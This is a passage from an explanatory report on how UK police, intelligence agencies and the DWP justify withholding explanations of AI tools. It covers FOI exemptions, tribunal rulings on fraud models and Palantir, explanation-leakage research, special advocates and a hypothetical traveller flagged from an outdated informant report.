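The criteria will face an early test, because the government also wants to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement". It has usually defended the cameras as a way to catch dangerous people. A regulator would have to decide whether finding someone who has overstayed a visa justifies scanning the face of everyone on a high street.

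### What the public says it wants

CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, surveyed 10,114 people aged 14 and over online for its *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Of these, 61.3% supported police use of AI and 19.1% opposed it. Respondents' strongest concern was that police would blame the AI when something went wrong.

CENTRIC asked how much trust various measures would give them. The table leaves out neutral answers.

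| Measure | Considerable or very high trust | Slight or no trust |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the AI and justifying its use | 30.4% | 39.0% |
| Compensation and redress | 33.3% | 35.5% |
| Enforced changes after harm | 33.4% | 35.2% |

Close monitoring and effective accountability did better, with 38.5% and 40.0% respectively saying they would have considerable or very high trust. These were the only two measures that more people trusted than distrusted. Three-quarters (75.5%) wanted a mandatory accountability process before police deploy AI, and fewer than 20% thought police use of AI was already accountable enough.

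These answers are about trust, so they don't show that explanations are useless to someone who wants to dispute an arrest. The word "effective" also favours accountability in the survey, because few people would object to something that works by definition. CENTRIC develops accountability tools for police, so it has an interest in the result, although accountability's lead of nearly ten percentage points over explanation is large for a sample of this size.

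People's acceptance of AI varied widely by use. While 62.4% accepted AI that identifies possible child abusers, only 27.4% accepted AI that answers 999 calls and decides whether to send officers. Demand for independent oversight varied less, and 36.7% wanted it even for a system that orders police uniforms. A regulator that tried to meet every such demand would have less time for tools that can lead to someone's detention.

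A 2025 CETaS study of attitudes to national security combined a poll of 3,554 adults with a citizens' panel of 33. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reports that more people supported than opposed a national security agency processing data, even identifiable medical records. Support was slightly lower for regional police forces. People opposed sharing the data with political parties or companies, and only one in ten supported collecting data for predictive tools.

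That support comes from people who mostly know little about the agencies. In the poll, 61% said they understood the agencies' work only slightly or not at all, and 7% said they understood it a lot. Concern rose when people learned about particular activities, such as collecting facial recognition data. The panel members, who had more time to consider the subject than poll respondents, worried about accuracy and fairness and wanted safeguards.

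## What security prevents from being explained

The intelligence agencies can't tell the public much more about their work without also telling the people they investigate. But "security" is a vague reason for refusing an explanation because it can mean five different things, and a refusal that makes sense for one may not make sense for another.

### Five reasons and their legal forms

| Reason | Example of what stays secret | Main legal forms |
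|---|---|---|
| Protecting a source | An informant supplied the phone number that a tool matched | Classification and need to know; "neither confirm nor deny"; public interest immunity |
| Hiding methods and coverage | An agency can't read messages sent through a particular app | Classification; freedom of information exemptions; the national security exemption in data protection law |
| Preventing evasion | Ten new payers in a day trigger an alert | The freedom of information exemption for law enforcement |
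| Protecting an investigation | A bank has reported one of its customers | The offence of tipping off; public interest immunity |
| Protecting a supplier's trade secrets | How a company's software weighs each input | Contract terms; the freedom of information exemption for commercial interests |

Agencies guard sources most strictly, because an informant may be killed if the people around him find out who he is. The government classifies its documents as official, secret or top secret. Even people with the right clearance may read a document only if they need it for their work, a condition known as *need to know*.

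An agency can respond to an outsider's request by *neither confirming nor denying* that it holds the information. It has to do this even when it holds nothing, because if it denied journalists' wrong guesses and refused to comment only on right ones, each refusal would confirm the guess. In the ICO's *Metropolitan Police Service (Police and Criminal Justice) 166029* (2022), the Met had released some information about its spending on informants but would neither confirm nor deny holding the rest, and the regulator accepted this.

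The Freedom of Information Act 2000 has two exemptions that help to keep methods secret. Section 23 covers information that comes from or concerns bodies such as GCHQ and the National Crime Agency, and an authority can rely on it without weighing the public interest in disclosure. Section 24 covers other information that has to stay secret for national security, but requires the authority to weigh that interest. Kent Police used both to avoid saying whether it held information about equipment for covertly capturing communications data, and the ICO's *Kent Police (Police and Criminal Justice)* (2018) upheld this for most of the request. Data protection law has its own national security exemption, which can block a request for reasons under section 98. A minister can sign a certificate that the exemption is needed, and a person directly affected can appeal to a tribunal.

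A bank employee commits the offence of tipping off if she reveals that the bank has made a suspicious activity report and this is likely to harm an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. She therefore can't show the student with the concert tickets why the model flagged him, however good the explanation is. In a criminal trial, the prosecution can ask the judge for *public interest immunity*, which allows it to withhold relevant material if disclosing it would seriously harm the public interest. If the trial can't be fair without the material, the prosecution must disclose it or drop the case.

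The need to protect an investigation should end when the investigation does. A police force that still refuses to explain a match two years after closing the case needs another reason, such as protecting an informant who may be in danger for the rest of their life.

Trade secrets differ from the other restrictions because the buyer agreed to keep them. Before signing, a force can insist on exceptions for testers, courts and auditors, to avoid the position South Wales Police faced in the Bridges case. Trade secrets also cover less than forces sometimes suggest. Palantir told Computer Weekly that customers entirely control how its software processes data. If so, a force can explain which records it searches, and why, without revealing any of Palantir's code.

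### When the analyst can't see the data

The need-to-know rule also applies to the analyst. Suppose she receives a ranked list of people who may be raising money for a terrorist group. A man called Karim is third, mainly because of "contact with known fundraisers". She also has a written report that Karim met a fundraiser in Leeds. The tool's data included an informant's statements, which she isn't cleared to read, and the Leeds report came from the same informant. Because secrecy prevents her from seeing this, she treats the ranking and the report as two separate pieces of evidence when both rely on one man's word.

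Blanchard and Taddeo recommend that analysts have access to the relevant dataset and enough technical skill to check how a system treats characteristics such as race. This is good advice for a system used in burglary cases, but it is hard to reconcile with the need-to-know principle when the data could identify an informant. Their review, which draws mostly on American literature, also describes analysts who keep information out of shared systems for fear of exposing a source or themselves. Analysts often pass on the context of a report in conversation, so a shared system may not contain it. For example, a handler might tell a colleague that an informant exaggerates when he is short of money, but never type it into a database.

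A colleague with wider clearance could check the data and send the analyst a note: "The tool has used reports from the same source as your Leeds report. Treat them as one source." The analyst would learn that the tool's output and her report share a source, but not who the informant is. She could then tell a minister how little evidence there is.

### The evasion argument

Organisations that look for fraud and other crimes often argue that offenders would use an explanation to avoid detection. The argument depends on five premises:

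1. The detail would tell offenders something they don't already know.
2. They would find it and understand it.
3. They could use it to change their behaviour and still commit the crime.
4. Other checks would not catch them.
5. The extra crime would do more harm than the secrecy does.

A bank's alert threshold of ten new payers in a day would probably satisfy all five premises, because a launderer who knew it could use nine. The fact that 96% of the bank's alerts are wrong fails the third premise, because a launderer couldn't work out from it what to change.

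### The Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, uses machine learning to flag claims that may be fraudulent. It isn't a police body, but its refusals to describe its models are unusually well documented. For *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) searched a public website and collected 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud tools. DWP fully answered seven and partly answered 24. It based most of its full or partial refusals on section 31, the law enforcement exemption, because it feared that fraudsters would use the information to avoid detection. The ICO upheld one such refusal, about the models for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, in *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024).

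A request by Jake Hurfurt, a privacy campaigner, led to a detailed test of the argument. In April 2022 he asked DWP for its assessments of the data protection risks of using AI and profiling against fraud. DWP eventually released five of them with redactions, and he appealed for more. He lost in the First-tier Tribunal nearly four years after his request (*Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor*, 2026).

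DWP had already published that it used AI against fraud and which types of personal data it processed. But the tribunal accepted that criminals could combine harmless-looking details from several sources into something useful. Lawyers call this the *mosaic effect*.

The tribunal relied largely on common sense for the third premise, reasoning that a thief who knows where the CCTV cameras are will steal somewhere else. DWP's evidence was thin. It produced press reports of two large benefit frauds, but there was no suggestion that either gang had known how the department processed data. The gangs used stolen identities and forged documents, and one resubmitted rejected claims until DWP paid. A DWP witness didn't know whether criminals had ever exploited unpublished information about the department's systems, because another team dealt with that.

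The tribunal gave DWP's opinion no significant weight but still found a real risk that criminals would use the details. That is reasonable, because criminals can't exploit details DWP has never released, and so a lack of past cases doesn't show that release would be safe.

The ruling is less help to an organisation that wants to avoid explaining an AI output. The tribunal said that most of the redacted text had nothing to do with AI, bias or automated decisions, so releasing it would have added little to public understanding of those subjects. The case for disclosure would have been much stronger if the request had been for the model's error rates.

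The size of the benefit from secrecy also matters for the fifth premise. DWP has a model that flags requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. In a letter reported in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, DWP said the model had directly saved less than £5m in three years. Staff had rejected about 7,000 requests that it flagged. DWP added that its wider controls had prevented far more fraud. Disclosure could lose more money than the model has saved, since a gang that knew the model's weak points could make thousands of new claims. Even so, DWP should have to estimate that loss before it keeps everything about the model secret.

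### Which details would help an offender

| Detail about a fraud model | Would it help an offender? |
|---|---|
| Which answers raise the score, and by how much | Yes, he can change his answers |
| How often the department checks claims against other records | Yes, he can act between checks |
| The name and version of the software | Yes, if it has a known security flaw |
| Whether the model flags some groups more than others | Slightly, if he is choosing an identity to steal |
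| How often it flags honest claimants | Hardly at all |
| That staff also check a random sample of low-scoring claims | No, and it may put him off |

DWP's own disclosures didn't follow this pattern. Currie and Spring found that it had told requesters about the random sample but refused to give error rates for its analytical tools.

DWP also at first refused to release its analysis of whether the advances model treated groups fairly. The version it later released to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, showed "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. A gang with a large stock of stolen identities could conceivably use these results to choose which identities to use. But without the results,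 claimants and MPs couldn't have known to ask about the disparities.

Requesters who complained to the ICO sometimes got documents that DWP had refused to others. This makes little sense as a defence against evasion, because a freedom of information release is legally a release to the whole world. Once one person has a document, refusing the same version to the next person won't stop a fraudster from reading it. The First-tier Tribunal found that DWP keeps no register of what it has released, so it would also struggle to work out what a new detail would reveal when combined with earlier releases.

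### Police refusals about Palantir

Police have used the same argument to avoid saying whether they use Palantir's software at all. The campaign group Good Law Project asked all 45 UK forces, and 35 refused to answer, according to The Canary, a left-wing news site. Democracy for Sale's *Uncovered* reports that a central unit of the National Police Chiefs' Council had advised forces to neither confirm nor deny using it. In advice that Police Scotland has released, the unit distinguished between admitting that police in general use commercial search tools and confirming that one force uses a particular tool.

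The police could argue that if every force answered, a gang could work out which forces can link its crimes and operate in the areas of those that can't. This is another example of the mosaic effect, and it might matter for a gang that steals cars in six counties.

But Palantir had already made some of this information public. Its UK head told the Telegraph in 2025 that it worked with almost a dozen forces, as *Palantir* (Colbert and Chowdhury, 2026) points out. The third premise is even weaker. A burglar who learns that his local force has bought Palantir's software still doesn't know which records it combines or what officers search for. He could move to another county, but few burglars would move for that reason.

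Greater Manchester Police (2024) refused to say whether it had a contract, and refused again when a later requester pointed out that the Bedfordshire and Leicestershire forces had confirmed theirs. The second refusal had some justification, because the other forces' answers revealed nothing about Manchester, but Greater Manchester Police still had to show how its own answer would help a criminal.

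In September 2025 the ICO's *Chief Constable Surrey Police* (2025) held that neither the national security nor the law enforcement exemption entitled Surrey to refuse to confirm or deny that it held the requested information. The ICO (2025) made the same decision that day about Nottinghamshire, Hertfordshire and Cambridgeshire. The forces had to say whether they held any information, but could still argue for withholding it.

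Leicestershire had already confirmed its contract, so the dispute was about the details. In January, the ICO's *Chief Constable Leicestershire Police* (2026) let the force withhold most of the information requested but ordered it to release most of the contract itself. In April, the regulator rejected the force's claim that a request for a redacted copy was vexatious. Lancashire refused to answer at first, then confirmed a contract worth £860,420. By August 2026, Colbert and Chowdhury could name six forces that had processed data with Palantir's software.

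The ICO still accepts some refusals. In *National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC)* (2026), it let the council neither confirm nor deny holding information about Dataminr, a company that scans social media and other public sources for early signs of events. One plausible difference from the refusals it rejects is that people who knew police were watching their posts could easily stop posting.

Some details that are essential to an explanation would also help an offender. One Palantir application in Bedfordshire uses the data on a person's phone to map where they have been. The force refused to tell Computer Weekly how the application works, so the locations might come from the phone's apps, internet addresses or phone masts. A drug dealer who knew the source could switch off the right setting. But an analyst needs to know whether a dot on the map is accurate to ten metres or two kilometres,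 and so does a defence lawyer whose client lives a kilometre from the crime. The force could give the margin of error for each dot without publishing how the application calculates it.

### What explanations can leak

Even if each explanation is harmless, thousands of them together may reveal how a model works or what it learned from.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether a model's explanations could reveal that a particular person's record was in its training data. They found that explanations produced by tracing an output back through the model's internal calculations could leak a significant amount of this information. If a model were trained on the records of people MI5 had investigated, a person could learn from its explanations that MI5 had investigated them.

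Explanations can also help outsiders to copy a model. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues reconstructed models from explanations that show how sensitive a score is to each input, using far fewer queries than they would have needed with the outputs alone. A competitor could use such a copy instead of paying for the original, and a money launderer could test transactions on it without the bank noticing.

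In both studies, the researchers could put many cases to a model and get a numerical explanation for each one. A man who receives one sentence about why officers stopped him can't do that. The risk is greatest when outsiders can query a tool freely, so an organisation can reduce it by keeping the detailed numbers for its own staff and limiting how many cases anyone else can submit. It should also avoid explanations that cite earlier cases, because a sentence such as "This payment resembles one made by Mr Hale" discloses information from Mr Hale's record without the reader having to calculate anything.

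### Summaries and special advocates

A court can examine secret material without publishing it. In a *closed hearing*, the judge sees the material in the absence of the person it concerns, who gets a summary, called a *gist*.

Part of Hurfurt's appeal was heard in closed session. The tribunal and the Information Commissioner's lawyer questioned DWP's witnesses, covering the areas he had asked about. The lawyer got one witness to agree that risks to claimants' rights were different from risks to DWP's computer systems. The next morning DWP agreed to release more about the risks to claimants. The First-tier Tribunal then gave Hurfurt a gist of the session. He could learn from it that a witness had given examples of suspected attempts to obtain information about DWP's systems, but not what the examples were, so he could not dispute them.

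The secret questioning therefore helped him somewhat, but nobody there represented him, and the Commissioner's lawyer was opposing his appeal. In more serious cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a *special advocate* sees the secret material and argues for the excluded person. Once she has seen it, she can't discuss the case with him without permission, so even if she can say that a report looks unreliable, she can't simply ask him where he was on the day it describes.

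In AF (No 3) in 2009, the House of Lords considered how much the government must disclose to men under control orders, which restricted where terrorism suspects could live and whom they could meet. The judges held that the government must tell a suspect enough about the allegations for him to give his special advocate effective instructions. If he gets only general assertions and the case against him rests decisively on secret evidence, the hearing is unfair. The government does not have to name its sources or disclose all the evidence.

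The ruling requires disclosure of the substance of the allegations, which need not include an explanation of the output. Telling a man "You are involved in terrorism" would not be enough, but "You gave money to a man in Bradford in March" would be, because he could reply that he was in hospital. By the same reasoning, "a system rated you as high risk" should not be enough either, because it gives him no specific claim to rebut. If a tool linked him to Bradford by mistake, he might be able to disprove the link without hearing about the tool.

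His special advocate could ask how often the tool is wrong, but she would need a technical expert with security clearance to check the answer. Special advocates have long complained that in practice they can't call their own evidence.

The ruling also doesn't apply to every closed hearing. In 2011 the Supreme Court held in Tariq that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance was not automatically entitled to the same level of detail in his discrimination claim. The judges treated losing a job as less serious than severe restrictions on liberty.

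### Inspection behind closed doors

Inspectors with clearance can see material that the person affected can't, and can look for patterns across many cases. In 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had found some evidence of bias towards older claimants when it tested its models before launch. The audit office could report this without publishing how the models scored anyone.

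Blanchard and Taddeo want an independent body to assess whether each use of AI by the intelligence agencies is justified. The assessments would stay confidential, but the public would know who had made them, and the body would share responsibility for misuse. Sharing responsibility would give it a stronger reason than an adviser has to examine each use closely, but may also make it less willing to report failures.

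Inspection can't replace a hearing for the person affected. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors might check 50 matches out of 5,000 and find a fault that affects hundreds of people, but they would probably never open the file of a particular traveller who missed her connection because of a match.

### A traveller flagged from a secret source

Suppose Leila, a nurse from Manchester, flies home from Istanbul. A tool ranks the 180 passengers on her flight and puts her first, with a score of 88 out of 100. Officers question her for three hours under counter-terrorism powers, copy the contents of her phone and let her go.

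Leila's phone number produced most of the score. An informant had reported 18 months earlier that it belonged to a man who raises money for terrorists, and only three people in the man's group knew it. The man has since given up the number, and the phone company reissued it to Leila in January, so the tool's match was correct but the informant's report was out of date.

| | What they can learn | What stays secret from them |
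|---|---|---|
| Analyst | A phone number from a secret report contributed most to the score; the report is 18 months old and nothing else supports it | Who the informant is and how few people knew the number |
| Inspector | The informant's report, the tool's test results and other matches based on old numbers | Nothing relevant to the inspection |
| Judge in a closed hearing | The report, the match, the test results and the officers' reasons | The informant's name, unless the case depends on it |
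| Leila | Which power the officers used, how to complain and perhaps a gist | The role of her phone number |

The analyst can prevent the mistake if she sees the date of the report. Phone companies reissue numbers, so she can check when this one last changed owner before anyone stops Leila. The inspector can find out how many other travellers now have a number that once belonged to a suspect, and recommend that the tool ignore old numbers until someone has checked them.

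Leila could clear up the confusion in a sentence, but nobody can tell her which question to answer. The officers could solve this by asking everyone they stop how long they have had their phone number, address and email account. Leila would say "since January", and the question would reveal nothing about the informant.

If Leila sues, the judge may hold a closed hearing, though after Tariq it is uncertain how detailed a gist she would get for a three-hour stop. The agency might offer "We had information linking you to a person under investigation", which she could only deny. Her special advocate could argue for "information linking your contact details to a person under investigation". The agency might object that this comes too close to revealing the phone number, and the judge would have to decide whether it puts the informant at risk. If the judge allowed it, Leila could tell her lawyer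 that she got a new number in January.
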